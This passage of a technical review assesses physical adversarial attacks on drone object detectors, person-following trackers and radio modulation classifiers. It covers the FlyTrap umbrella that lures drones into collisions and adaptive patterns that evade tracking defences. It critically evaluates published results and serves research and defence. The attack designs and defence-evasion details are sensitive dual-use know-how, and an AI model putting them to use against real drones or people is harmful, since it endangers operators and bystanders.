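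Woo and Lee returned to this experiment in May 2026 with new software tests of the same type of detector, but they did not add a second field test. They credit their table of outdoor results to Du and colleagues, and all eleven values match the earlier paper. The two papers therefore provide only one set of outdoor measurements.

Woo and Lee compare three placements: a sheet on the car's roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and two ground strips, one along each side. They tested the two-strip version only in software.

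Both papers measure the attack by its effect on objectness, a score between 0 and 1 with which YOLOv3 rates how likely a box is to contain an object. In software, each picture exists with and without the pattern, so the researchers can calculate an average objectness reduction rate (AORR):

$$\mathrm{AORR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_k-\hat{s}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of cars the detector finds in the original pictures, $s_k$ is the score of car $k$ without the pattern, and $\hat{s}_k$ is its score with the pattern. If a car's score falls from 0.90 to 0.13, the reduction is about 86%.

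Outdoors, no two frames match exactly, because the light, the camera and sometimes the car have moved between the two recordings. The researchers therefore compare averages, using the objectness score ratio (OSR):

$$\mathrm{OSR}=\frac{\text{average score in frames with the pattern}}{\text{average score in frames without it}}$$

A strong attack gives a high AORR and a low OSR. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds roughly to a reduction of 75%.

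| Placement | Software: reduction with optimised pattern | Software: reduction with random pattern | Side street: score ratio outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 0.197–0.343 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| Two strips beside the car | 67.4% | 15.7% | not tested |

The software figures come from Woo and Lee, and the outdoor ratios come from Du and colleagues. The three strips performed best in software, with a reduction of 85.51%, but not outdoors.

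For the roof pattern in the side street, Du and colleagues' simulation predicted a reduction of 71%, which is within the range of about 66% to 80% that the outdoor ratios correspond to. However, the range of 0.197 to 0.343 in Woo and Lee's abstract covers only this scene, where the camera was in a building.

The car park was the only scene filmed from a drone, and the ratios for the three cars there were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. In software, the optimised pattern had reduced objectness in the car park by 88%, and a random pattern had reduced it by 51%. The optimised pattern therefore did worse outdoors on two of the cars than a random one had done in software, slightly on one and by a wide margin on the other. Both of these cars had also stood in the sun in the side street, where their ratios were only 0.251 and 0.285, so the choice of car and the lighting can't easily explain the weaker effect.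 The two scenes also differed in height, surroundings and pattern, because the researchers optimised the patterns separately for each scene, and it isn't possible to tell from the measurements which difference mattered most.

A lower score also doesn't always mean a missed car. Suppose a car normally scores 0.90 and the software discards boxes below 0.50. A ratio of 0.343 would reduce the score to 0.31, and the detector would miss the car. A ratio of 0.746 would reduce it to 0.67, and the detector would still report the car. The averages also combine frames with high and low scores, and a drone that films a car for several seconds may need to recognise it in only a few frames.

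In the outdoor test, Du and colleagues did not film an important control, a car with a random pattern printed on the same paper. The share of the effect that comes from merely covering the roof depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's software tests, a random roof pattern had 40% of the optimised pattern's effect on objectness and 72% of its effect on average precision. Average precision fell from 56.2% to 20.0% with the random pattern and to 6.0% with the optimised one.

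The two papers' findings about weather also depend on the choice of measure. Both teams optimised some patterns on pictures with simulated rain, snow, fog and autumn colours to make them work in more conditions. Woo and Lee compared these with patterns trained without simulated weather, using three placements on both ordinary and weather-altered test pictures. The weather-trained patterns reduced objectness less in all six comparisons. For the roof pattern on ordinary pictures, the reduction was 53.8% with weather training and 72.6% without it. Du and colleagues had found the same for roof patterns in both scenes, and Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather does not necessarily help.

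In the same six comparisons, however, Woo and Lee's figures for the detector's average precision were lower with the patterns trained with simulated weather, for example 4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof pattern. Training with weather thus made the patterns worse at lowering the detector's confidence but slightly better at spoiling its final detections. Du and colleagues filmed outdoors only with patterns trained without weather, and only in sun and shade, so it remains unknown whether such training helps in real rain or fog.

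Other researchers have been more optimistic about patterns beside the target. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that aerial detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings. They therefore placed their patterns around the object and left the object itself uncovered. They claim strong results in real scenes and good transfer between detectors. Du and colleagues' strips were a narrower version of the same idea, and their mixed outdoor results suggest that much depends on the layout.

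### Camouflage for whole vehicles and people

A flat pattern on a vehicle's roof becomes less visible as a drone approaches from the side. Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle avoids this problem, but it has to work on curved surfaces and from every direction.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes one of the more systematic tests. The researchers optimised a camouflage pattern for a car against YOLOv3 and also tested it on other detectors. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they viewed the car from all around in two-degree steps and from eight elevations between ground level and 60° above the horizon. They also printed the pattern on a 1:24 scale model and photographed it from various angles and distances. The highest simulated view was 30° short of directly overhead, so the test suits ground robots and low, slanting drone views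 better than a drone looking straight down.

Bright abstract patterns hide a vehicle from detection software but attract human attention. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) aims to fool detectors without making the vehicle conspicuous to people. An image-editing model repaints the vehicle to match its immediate surroundings or to borrow visual themes from the wider scene, while a further objective lowers the detector's score. The paper reports that the results look less conspicuous than earlier designs and also work on unseen detectors and in the physical world.

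The paper acknowledges that a single photograph does not show how much of a pixel's brightness comes from the paint and how much from light, shape and shadow. An edited picture may therefore show a vehicle that no fixed coat of paint could reproduce as the sun moves. Matching the surroundings also worked less well in ground-level pictures, where the area around a vehicle in the image may include objects far behind it.

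*VFACamou* (2026) pursues similar aims with clothing patterns meant to hide people from both human observers and several detectors as a drone changes its distance and viewpoint. It reports significantly lower detection rates. Patterns on clothing must also work despite folds in the fabric and body movement.

### Patterns that also work in infrared

Thermal cameras detect heat radiation, so a pattern of printed colours may look different in their images or hardly appear at all. The TNO overlay calculated for visible light reduced average precision by only 7% on daytime infrared video and 2% at night. An attack on a system that combines visible-light and thermal cameras has to be designed for both from the start.

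*CDUPatch* (2025) optimises one coloured pattern for both visible-light and infrared images. It uses a small model, trained on photographs of printed colours taken with both kinds of camera, to predict how each colour appears in infrared. In *MEC-Patch* (2026), Huang, Nie and colleagues object that methods of this type depend on temperature differences, which change with sunlight, wind and the state of the vehicle.

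Huang and colleagues rely instead on emissivity, a property of a surface that determines how strongly it radiates at a given temperature. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power radiated by each square metre:

$$j=\epsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

where $\epsilon$ is the emissivity, $\sigma$ a physical constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. If two parts of a pattern have the same temperature, the ratio of their radiation is $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$ on a hot day and on a cold one. The whole pattern becomes brighter or dimmer, but its parts keep their relative brightness.

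This argument leaves out reflection. An opaque surface that radiates less also reflects more heat from its surroundings, which partly fills in the dark areas. If the surroundings have a uniform temperature $T_s$, the difference in radiation between the two parts is

$$\Delta j=(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)\,\sigma\,\big(T^4-T_s^4\big)$$

For a surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and surroundings at 290 kelvin, the pattern's contrast is only about 13% of what emission alone would produce. The pattern vanishes when the two temperatures are equal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge reflection but treat emission as dominant when the object is warmer than its surroundings. Their evidence comes from detailed simulations, in which they report that the patch deceives current detectors that combine both kinds of image. Outdoors, the contrast would still vary with the sky and the weather.

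### Why software results overstate field results

Printing, distance, angle and blur remove part of a pattern before it reaches the detector. How researchers design and score software tests can also widen the gap between software and physical results.

One reason is that a pattern can be tailored to a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated overhead pictures with their SegFormer-B0 model. Printable decals optimised separately for each picture succeeded on all 24, while a single printable decal designed for many vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of them. On the full test set, which has a greater range of heights and angles, the single decal succeeded 13% of the time, as reported above.

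The tailored decals also made the model lose 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3% for the shared decal. An image in which most of a vehicle disappears around a small patch may therefore show an attack that works only on that image.

Manufacturing requirements reduced the attack's success more. In another of the researchers' tests, a decal with unrestricted pixels succeeded against the same model on 4.2% of vehicles. A decal of equal size succeeded on 0.1% after they limited its detail and colours and required it to resemble an ordinary design.

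In some software tests, the failures attributed to the pattern also include ones that any object on the roof would cause. When Shrestha and colleagues tested detectors, an ordinary decal produced much of the optimised decal's apparent effect. They report the share as between half and nine tenths, but their figures for one detector, Faster R-CNN, give about a third.

The attacker in these tests often has advantages that a real opponent would lack. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector, and they optimised their patterns on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park where they later filmed. Their experiment is therefore useful for estimating what a well-informed attacker might achieve, but poor for predicting how a pattern would perform against an unfamiliar drone over an unfamiliar road.

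### What a failed patch leaves open

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports the strongest negative result. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, had a drone follow a Jeep around a rural property in California's Mojave Desert and recorded 22 video sequences with and without printed patches. They called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and concluded that adversarial examples did not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time.

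A year earlier, Du and colleagues had called the same type of attack a realistic threat. Differences in test conditions explain much of the disagreement. The desert drone flew mostly at about 120 m, two to three times as high as the Australian cameras. With the 80° lens used in the pixel calculation, a metre on the ground would cover only about nine pixels at the video's full width. Hartnett and colleagues optimised their patches on pictures from other places, including satellite images, while the Australian team used pictures of the actual scene. Bright sun, dust and trees also altered or hid the desert patches.

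The same conditions make the desert test a poor measure of the detectors' robustness. The researchers used four versions of Faster R-CNN, none tuned to the site, and glare and dust made the Jeep harder to detect in the first place. They did not test the small, compressed models that small vehicles carry. They also warn that they explored only a few of the possible settings and judged some results by eye. Their experiment supports the claim that a patch made for one setting can easily fail in another, but it provides much less evidence about how well a patch works in the setting it was made for.

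Shrestha and colleagues printed one of their decals for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances, so that they filled as many pixels as full-size vehicles seen from the air. The decal never made the detector miss the vehicle in 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights, though such a small sample can leave room for doubt.

All 21 trials failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 13.3%, so the researchers could rule out only higher rates, not the 12.1% their simulation had predicted. The photographs came from just seven camera positions. If each position counts as a single trial, the same calculation rules out only rates above about 35%.

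The decal succeeded in one picture taken from closer than the simulated range, where the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. The researchers left this picture out of the calculation because of the distance. A single success can't establish a rate, but it fits the simulation's prediction that the decal works better at close range.

A pattern may also fail because the search that produced it missed a better one. In Woo and Lee's software tests, changing only how strongly the optimiser smoothed the pattern raised the reduction in objectness from 33% to 81%. Shrestha and colleagues tried three sets of colours with the same number of inks and similar lightness and saturation, and the success rate varied from 3.5% to 13.6%.

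They also nearly took a failed attack as evidence that a model was robust. Their first attack on a segmentation model called UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded on 0.5% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary decal, even though they had full access to the model. The optimisation record showed that the attack had been getting worse as the search went on. After they corrected the procedure, the success rate rose to 5.9%. The corrected attack succeeded on 16.2% of vehicles against a related model with a different internal design, so UPerNet-Swin-T's design may offer some protection, but far less than the first attempt suggested.

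## Tests on drones that follow a person

Some small camera drones can follow a person at a steady distance once the user marks that person on the screen. Consumer brands sell this function under names such as Active Track. *FlyTrap* (2026), by Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, describes an umbrella with an optimised pattern that draws such a drone towards the person holding it. The team ran closed-loop tests on the follow function, the only kind of test that can show where a drone flies when its model makes a mistake.

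Earlier physical attacks on trackers used television screens, printed paper or projected light. Xie and colleagues say these attacks manipulated the tracker's output but did not address the distance control that depends on it. An operator can often recover from a lost target by selecting the person again. But if an attack on distance control brings the drone within reach, the operator may lose the drone, because someone can catch it in a net or knock it down.

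### How a smaller box shortens the distance

According to Xie and colleagues, the most widely used control method uses only the tracker's box. The drone keeps the box centred in the picture and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. An object of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears $p=fs/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone advances until the box returns to its original size.

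The drone reacts in the same way if the person stands still and the box shrinks for some other reason. Let $d_0$ be the starting distance, and let $k$ be the height of the reported box divided by the height of a correct one. The drone comes to rest where

$$k\,\frac{fs}{d}=\frac{fs}{d_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=k\,d_0$$

A tracker that reports the box at half its true side length therefore brings the drone from 12 m to 6 m.

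The factor $k$ has to be a ratio of lengths. A box with half the correct area has sides 71% of the correct length, so it would bring the drone only to 8.5 m. Xie and colleagues define their "shrink rate" as a ratio of areas but treat it as a ratio of lengths in their derivation, so they overstate the effect when they say that a rate of 0.5 halves the distance. This error doesn't affect the distances they measured.

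The formula also shows why causing a crash is much harder than shortening the distance. If the tracker locks onto a human-like figure in the pattern that is a quarter as tall as the real person, a drone following at 12 m flies to 3 m and stops, because the figure now looks as tall as the person did at the start. For the drone to come within half a metre, the reported box must shrink to 1/24 of its correct height. Xie and colleagues therefore made a second, progressive pattern. They simulated the umbrella's appearance at decreasing distances and optimised the pattern over all of them, so that the tracker selects an ever smaller part of it as the drone approaches.

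Recovery is harder because the tracker searches a region around its last box, and that region shrinks with the box. Once the box has shrunk onto the pattern, much of the scene lies outside the search region. In a video from *FlyTrap* (2025), the longer version of the paper, the box stays on the pattern as a second person walks close past the umbrella. The researchers added the pattern in software.

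### Comparing the pattern with a photograph

Before printing anything, the researchers tested their patterns on aerial videos of four people, filmed on grass, in car parks, on bare ground and on a road. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. They averaged the results over a range of size and confidence limits. The resulting percentage is useful for comparing patterns, but it is not the share of flights in which a drone would come closer.

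For comparison, they also placed an ordinary photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella, at the size that worked best. The photograph scored 36.0% on average across four trackers, the simple optimised pattern 33.9%, and the progressive one 53.6%. Optimisation alone therefore gave no advantage in these familiar scenes, because a small picture of a person was already a fairly good decoy.

The progressive pattern had a clearer advantage over the photograph in unfamiliar scenes. When both the person and the place were new, the pattern scored 34.0% and the photograph 12.6%. The pattern's score was well below the 53.6% it reached with familiar people and places, though Xie and colleagues call it slightly lower.

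### A drone carried by hand

For the first physical tests, the team built its own drone, with a known tracker and distance controller, and had the patterns printed on real umbrellas. These were white-box tests, as the team had optimised each pattern against the same tracker that the drone used. The optimisation videos also showed the same person and place as the tests.

An experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, both for safety and to make distances easier to measure, and stopped when the tracker's box was as large as at the start. The test therefore left out the effects of momentum, wind, vibration and the flight controller's limits, any of which could make the tracker lose the pattern or the drone overshoot.

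The researchers started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m and counted a trial as a success if the drone ended within a given range. They chose 9 m because it is the reach of a net gun. The 6 m limit comes from a separate attack that uses light against stereo cameras, which they did not carry out. Half a metre is close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella.

| Tracker and pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
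|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, simple | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-AlexNet, simple | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, simple | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-MobileNet, simple | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The last column is stronger evidence than the 100% in the first, because every trial in the last column required a large movement. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four of them were already at 9 m or less before the attack began. The last column also fits the formula, since the simple patterns brought the drone closer but left it at a distance, while the progressive ones drew it all the way in.

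The true success rate could be lower than the seven out of seven observed. If the trials are independent, a pattern that works 65% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all seven.

### Ten flights with each commercial drone

Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, ten times each against the umbrellas, without access to the drones' software. An observer walked beside the flight path and estimated the drone's position from markers on the ground. The altitude came from the flight log or the controller's display.

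The Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but it never crashed, which here means ending within half a metre of the person. The Neo and the HoverAir follow from about 2 m by default, so they started within net range. The Neo crashed in 60% of its flights and the HoverAir in 80%. In some flights the drone collided at speed, and in one demonstration the person struck the HoverAir with the umbrella.

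A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen confirms the mechanism. The drone's tracking box shrinks onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then flies forwards at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. Its overall speed is about 5.6 metres per second, enough to cover 6 m in just over a second.

Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rates. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and eight in ten with a rate between about 44% and 97%, so the results don't show that the HoverAir is easier to crash than the Neo.

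The tests also don't establish why the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashing. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones don't check the state of the tracking before acting on it. But the lighter drones also started much closer. To bring a drone within half a metre, the box has to shrink to a quarter of its correct height when the drone starts 2 m away, and to a twenty-fourth when it starts 12 m away. According to DroneXL (2026), the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors either. Testing the drones from equal distances could separate these explanations, but the small drones' default settings apparently prevented this.

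### Why only one design worked

All the successful commercial flights used the same pattern, the simple one optimised against MixFormer. It contains a shape that resembles a standing person. The umbrellas designed against the other trackers failed on all three drones.

Software tests had suggested that patterns would transfer poorly to trackers other than the one they were made for. On those other trackers, a simple pattern scored 13.1% on average, and progressive patterns scored 4.0%. The MixFormer pattern with the human-like shape did best, at 18.2%. The patterns that could draw a known drone into a collision were therefore the least likely to work on an unknown one. The 100% crash rate in the hand-carried tests and the results on commercial drones come from different patterns, so it would be wrong to combine them into one claim about what an attacker can do.

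An umbrella also hides part of the person, which could disturb a tracker even without a pattern. The extended *FlyTrap* tested this by repeating the experiment ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the commercial drones reacted. It also compared the umbrellas' colours and found that one of the failed patterns had much the same distribution of brightness as the successful one, which makes colour an unlikely explanation.

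These controls show that the pattern mattered, but they do not show that optimising it made a difference. The successful design looks like a small person, and in the software tests an ordinary photograph did about as well as the simple patterns. The paper reports no flights of commercial drones with a printed photograph. If a photograph had worked equally well, the result would be a decoy rather than a strict adversarial example. The outcome would be the same for the drone's owner, but the remedy might differ, because training a network to resist optimised patterns does not necessarily teach it to ignore a picture of a person.

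### Three ways to check the tracker's output

Xie and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the attack. They chose three published defences, all designed for other vision tasks. They first ran their ordinary patterns against two of them, PercepGuard and VOGUES, then made adaptive patterns designed with knowledge of each defence. They ran all these tests in software or simulation.

| Alarm rate | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap pattern | Adaptive pattern |
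|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard relies on different kinds of objects moving differently in a picture. A small network takes the tracker's boxes from the last ten frames and uses their shape and movement to classify the object inside. If the result is anything other than a pedestrian, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The ordinary patterns often produced boxes that had the wrong shape or changed too suddenly.

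The adaptive patterns avoided this by making the tracker output a box with human proportions that shrinks gradually, as it would if someone were walking away. PercepGuard has no other evidence to check that box against. The extra requirement barely weakened the attack in software. Against MixFormer, the pattern's score fell only from 78.7% to 76.8%, and against one of the other trackers it rose.

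VOGUES uses additional networks to check the tracker's output. An object detector locates the person independently, and VOGUES raises an alarm if the detector's box overlaps too little with the tracker's. A pose estimator locates the person's limbs, and another network classifies whether their movement over time looks human. To pass both checks, a pattern has to fool the tracker, the detector and the pose estimator at once, consistently from frame to frame.

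The adaptive patterns did this only part of the time. The alarm rate still averaged 52.4%, ranging from 32% to 78% across trackers. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining alarms to the difficulty of reliably fooling an object detector across many frames and videos.

VOGUES failed mainly because it could not distinguish the attack from an ordinary umbrella, which hides the body and set off even more alarms. The tracker usually still works when the person carries an umbrella, so a drone that abandoned its task at every alarm would not be much use in the rain. The check might still be useful if an alarm only stopped the drone from coming closer. An alarm rate of about half would probably produce at least one warning during a slow approach lasting several seconds. The study did not test this response.

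The VOGUES result also comes from a modified version of the defence. Its developers had not released the network that judges human movement, so Xie and colleagues trained their own. They also adapted the defence to track one object instead of several. The original might have performed better or worse.

VisionGuard looks for attacks in the vehicle's motion rather than in its camera images. It predicts the drone's next speed values from recent ones and raises an alarm when the real values differ too much. This suits attacks on object detectors, because they often work in only some frames and so make the vehicle move jerkily. Attacks on trackers can be harder to detect this way. A tracker carries its result over from one frame to the next, so the false box shrinks smoothly and the drone moves as if it were following someone.

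In simulation, VisionGuard missed the attack at every alarm threshold the researchers tried, including those strict enough to cause false alarms during normal tracking. The evidence is limited to one attack sequence and one normal sequence, each about 13 seconds long, with movement along a single line. The Mini 4 Pro's dash at more than 5 metres per second was probably less smooth than the simulated movement, and the researchers did not run VisionGuard on it.

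The paper also reports no physical test of a pattern designed to pass any of these checks. Printing and real movement might make the box less regular and raise the alarm rate again.

None of the three defences measures the distance to the person independently. DroneXL suggests comparing the tracker's output with depth sensors, satellite positioning or motion sensors before the drone acts on it, but acknowledges that this is difficult on light consumer hardware. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence for this kind of tracker, and judged an existing image-cleaning method too slow for use in flight.

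### The manufacturers and the wider claims

The researchers told DJI and HoverAir about their findings before publishing them. In Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), a DJI spokesperson confirms that the company received the findings but declines to comment on the uses described, because its products "are not intended for military purposes". The spokesperson does not mention a fix, and the article quotes no response from HoverAir.

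The university's announcement makes broader claims than the experiments support. Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, warns that criminals could use the method against police drones and that it could hamper border patrols, but also says people could use it to stop a drone that is stalking them. Xie and colleagues did not test police or border-patrol drones. Bell also says the umbrella can work in varied weather and lighting, but Xie and colleagues do not report separate success rates for those conditions.

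The paper's claim that the attack is inconspicuous has a similar limit, because the survey behind it tested only what bystanders would notice. Xie and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day, and 58% did not notice the umbrella. Only 10 of the 200 picked the patterned umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. An operator watching the drone's video would also see the tracking box collapse onto the umbrella, but the survey did not ask anyone to look for that.

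### Drones that fly farther away or faster

The researchers optimised their patterns on video taken from up to 20 m away, about the limit of the follow function on many consumer drones. In offline tests with high-resolution video, some umbrellas still worked at 30 to 40 m. The extended *FlyTrap* contrasts these distances with the range of a police drone whose zoom camera can read a number plate from about 250 m and track a vehicle from 4.8 km.

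At such distances, the control formula is a greater obstacle to the attack than pixel count. With an 80° lens and a picture 3,840 pixels wide, a 1 m pattern covers about 9 pixels at 250 m, but a strong zoom lens would give it many more. Under the formula, a box at half its correct height would bring the drone from 250 m to 125 m, still far beyond the reach of a net. To bring it within 9 m, the box would have to shrink to less than 4% of its correct height. When the box shrinks, a drone might zoom in instead of flying closer. Someone on the ground may also never notice a drone so far away, and so have no reason to open the umbrella.

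Speed also makes the attack harder, because the umbrella has to face the camera. In simulation, the pattern still worked when the umbrella was aimed about 10° off, but lost much of its effect at 30°. When a drone passes sideways at 15 m/s, 20 m away, its direction from the umbrella changes by about 43° per second, so an umbrella held still is 10° off after roughly a quarter of a second. The commercial drones in the study were following a person who stood or crouched in one place, which made aiming much easier.

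The results apply least to drones that do not try to keep their distance. An attack drone is designed to steer into its target, so shrinking the tracker's box without moving it would not make the drone turn away. FlyTrap does suggest that a printed pattern can capture a tracker's box on a moving aircraft whose software the attacker has never seen. The flights did not test whether such a pattern could also pull the box sideways and keep hold of it during a fast approach.

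## Experiments on radio-signal classifiers

Research on radio attacks has relied even more on software than research on vision attacks. Researchers typically add a perturbation to stored I/Q samples and count how often the classifier's label changes. Few teams have transmitted a perturbation over the air. Gazit and colleagues did, but they ran their experiment in an office.

### RadioML and the effect of noise

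Many studies of modulation classifiers use RadioML, a family of public data sets of mostly simulated signals. The best-known set, RadioML 2016.10a, contains 220,000 short signals in eleven modulations. Each signal consists of 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers. The signals also cover 20 levels of signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), from −20 to 18 dB, which leaves 1,000 examples of each modulation at each level. The SNR compares the signal's power $P_s$ with the noise power $P_n$:

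$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

At −20 dB the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, and at 18 dB the signal is about 63 times as strong as the noise. Accuracy typically stays close to chance at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios, about 9% for eleven modulations. It climbs steeply as the signal approaches the strength of the noise, then levels off.

Classifiers make some mistakes even when there is almost no noise. For example, the modulations 16QAM and 64QAM encode data in 16 and 64 combinations of amplitude and phase, respectively. If each combination lasts more than two samples, a run of 128 samples can't contain all 64, so the two modulations can look alike. A single accuracy figure for the whole data set means little because it averages easy cases with impossible ones.

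A later dataset, RadioML 2018.01a, is larger and harder. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having more than 2.5 million signals in 24 modulations, with 1,024 I/Q samples per signal, and simulating more difficult radio paths.

### An optimised perturbation against random noise

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) gave an early demonstration of how vulnerable these classifiers are. They attacked a small network that the makers of RadioML had published with the 2016 data. With full knowledge of the network and the exact signal, they could make it mislabel every test signal at all three SNR levels they show, using a perturbation only as strong as the background noise.

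They then computed a universal perturbation, which halved the classifier's accuracy with only a tenth of the signal's power (a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB). Random noise of equal power reduced accuracy far less.

A simple calculation suggests why random noise harms the classifier less than an optimised perturbation of the same power. If a signal has an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal is as strong as the noise. Adding that much random noise doubles the noise power and lowers the SNR to 7 dB. The training data include many examples at 6 and 8 dB, so the classifier still works at 7 dB. An optimised perturbation adds the same power but concentrates it in a direction to which the network is sensitive.

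The linear classifier from the start of the report gives an idea of how much this can matter. When an input has $n$ numbers, aligned changes shift the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random ones of the same size. A RadioML signal has 256 numbers, so the factor is 16, and random noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to produce a typical shift of the same size. A signal from the later set has 2,048 numbers, which raises the difference to 33 dB. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide.

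Sadeghi and Larsson also computed the universal perturbation on a substitute network of a different design and shifted it in time by a random amount before adding it. It remained nearly as effective as the white-box version, and they concluded that an attacker does not need access to the model or synchronisation.

The experiment did not fully support that conclusion. The perturbation reached the classifier exactly as the attacker had computed it, with no fading, phase change or clock mismatch. The time shifts were also cyclic, so samples pushed off one end of the short run reappeared at the other.

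### What an ordinary filter removes

A more recent experiment shows that a routine step in the receiver can change the result. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) consider a transmitter that alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation. They used HisarMod2019.1, a public dataset with 26 modulations and several types of simulated radio path, and a larger, more modern network than Sadeghi and Larsson's.

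Wen and colleagues tested four standard attacks using perturbations 20 dB weaker than the signal, or a hundredth of its power. Without a filter, the attacks fooled the classifier on 92% to 98% of signals. The researchers then passed the altered signals through a filter that kept only the original signal's frequency band, as receivers commonly do before classification.

| Attack | Fooled without filter | Fooled after filter |
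|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% |
| Attack designed for the filter | 92.8% | 90.2% |

For the four standard attacks, the filter reduced the perturbation's power relative to the signal's by only about a quarter to a third, but it cut the success rates by more than half. Much of the attacks' success therefore seems to have come from the part of the perturbation outside the signal's band. Software tests that leave out the receiver's filter are likely to overstate how often such attacks succeed.

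The attack designed for the filter kept its effect because it put nearly all its power inside the signal's band, where a filter can't remove it without damaging the signal. It also succeeded on 88% to 90% of signals with other types and widths of filter. A component that wasn't intended as a defense can therefore stop an attack that ignores it but give little protection against one that adapts to it.

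Wen and colleagues, however, obtained the 90% under favourable conditions. They had full knowledge of the classifier and tested only signals at 18 dB, the highest SNR in the data. They did not compare the perturbations with random noise of the same power, and they left attacks on unknown classifiers and the effect of fading on the perturbation for later work.

In their scenario, the perturbation is part of the transmission it disguises, which avoids one of the main difficulties of a radio attack. The signal and perturbation share the same antenna, clock and path. An outside transmitter used to disrupt the classification of someone else's signal has none of these advantages.

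### Unknown paths and unsynchronised clocks

Kim and colleagues examined the harder case of an outside attacker, whose perturbation reaches the receiver by a separate path. They used the 2016 RadioML data and the same small network as Sadeghi and Larsson. They simulated all the radio paths, although they describe their attacks as over-the-air.

Perturbations computed without accounting for the path failed at low power, while those computed for the actual path did much better. An attacker who knew the exact path but not the signal also did better than one who knew the exact signal but only the path's statistical properties.

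In the simulation, a perturbation designed for one classifier had no effect on another that received it over a different path, because the perturbation suited only the path it was built for. A joint design could fool both classifiers, but only because the attacker knew both paths. This suggests that an attack finely tuned to one vehicle would often leave vehicles in other places unaffected.

The attack also transferred less well in the simulation than in the 2018 experiment. When the attacker's substitute had the same design as the target but different training data, the universal perturbation worked about as well as an attack based only on the path's statistics. When the substitute had one additional layer, the perturbation did about as badly at high power as one that ignored the path.

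The simulated paths may, however, distort the perturbation more than real paths would. The model gives each of the 128 samples its own fading value, and if these values are independent, the path scrambles the perturbation from one sample to the next. A real path changes very little over 128 samples, so it would weaken and rotate most of the perturbation by the same amount. A perturbation that ignores the path might therefore fail less completely in a real transmission than in this simulation.

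The simulation also made the attack too easy. Kim and colleagues assumed that the perturbation arrived in sync with the signal, and they did not test a frequency offset, the small difference between two transmitters' radio frequencies caused by their separate clocks.

The harm that an offset does to the attack depends on the length of the classifier's input. In the earlier example of a clock difference of one part in a million, the relative phase made 2,400 turns a second. If $\Delta f$ is that rate and $T$ the duration of one input, the best a fixed perturbation can achieve against a linear classifier is reduced by the factor

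$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\,\Delta f\,T)}{\pi\,\Delta f\,T}\right|$$

At a million samples a second, the phase turns by about 110° during a 128-sample input, and the factor is 0.85. During a 1,024-sample input, it turns almost two and a half times, and the factor falls to 0.13. Experiments on the short signals of the 2016 data set therefore don't show the problem that an unsynchronised attacker would have with a classifier that takes longer inputs.

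### Hiding one type of drone from a detector

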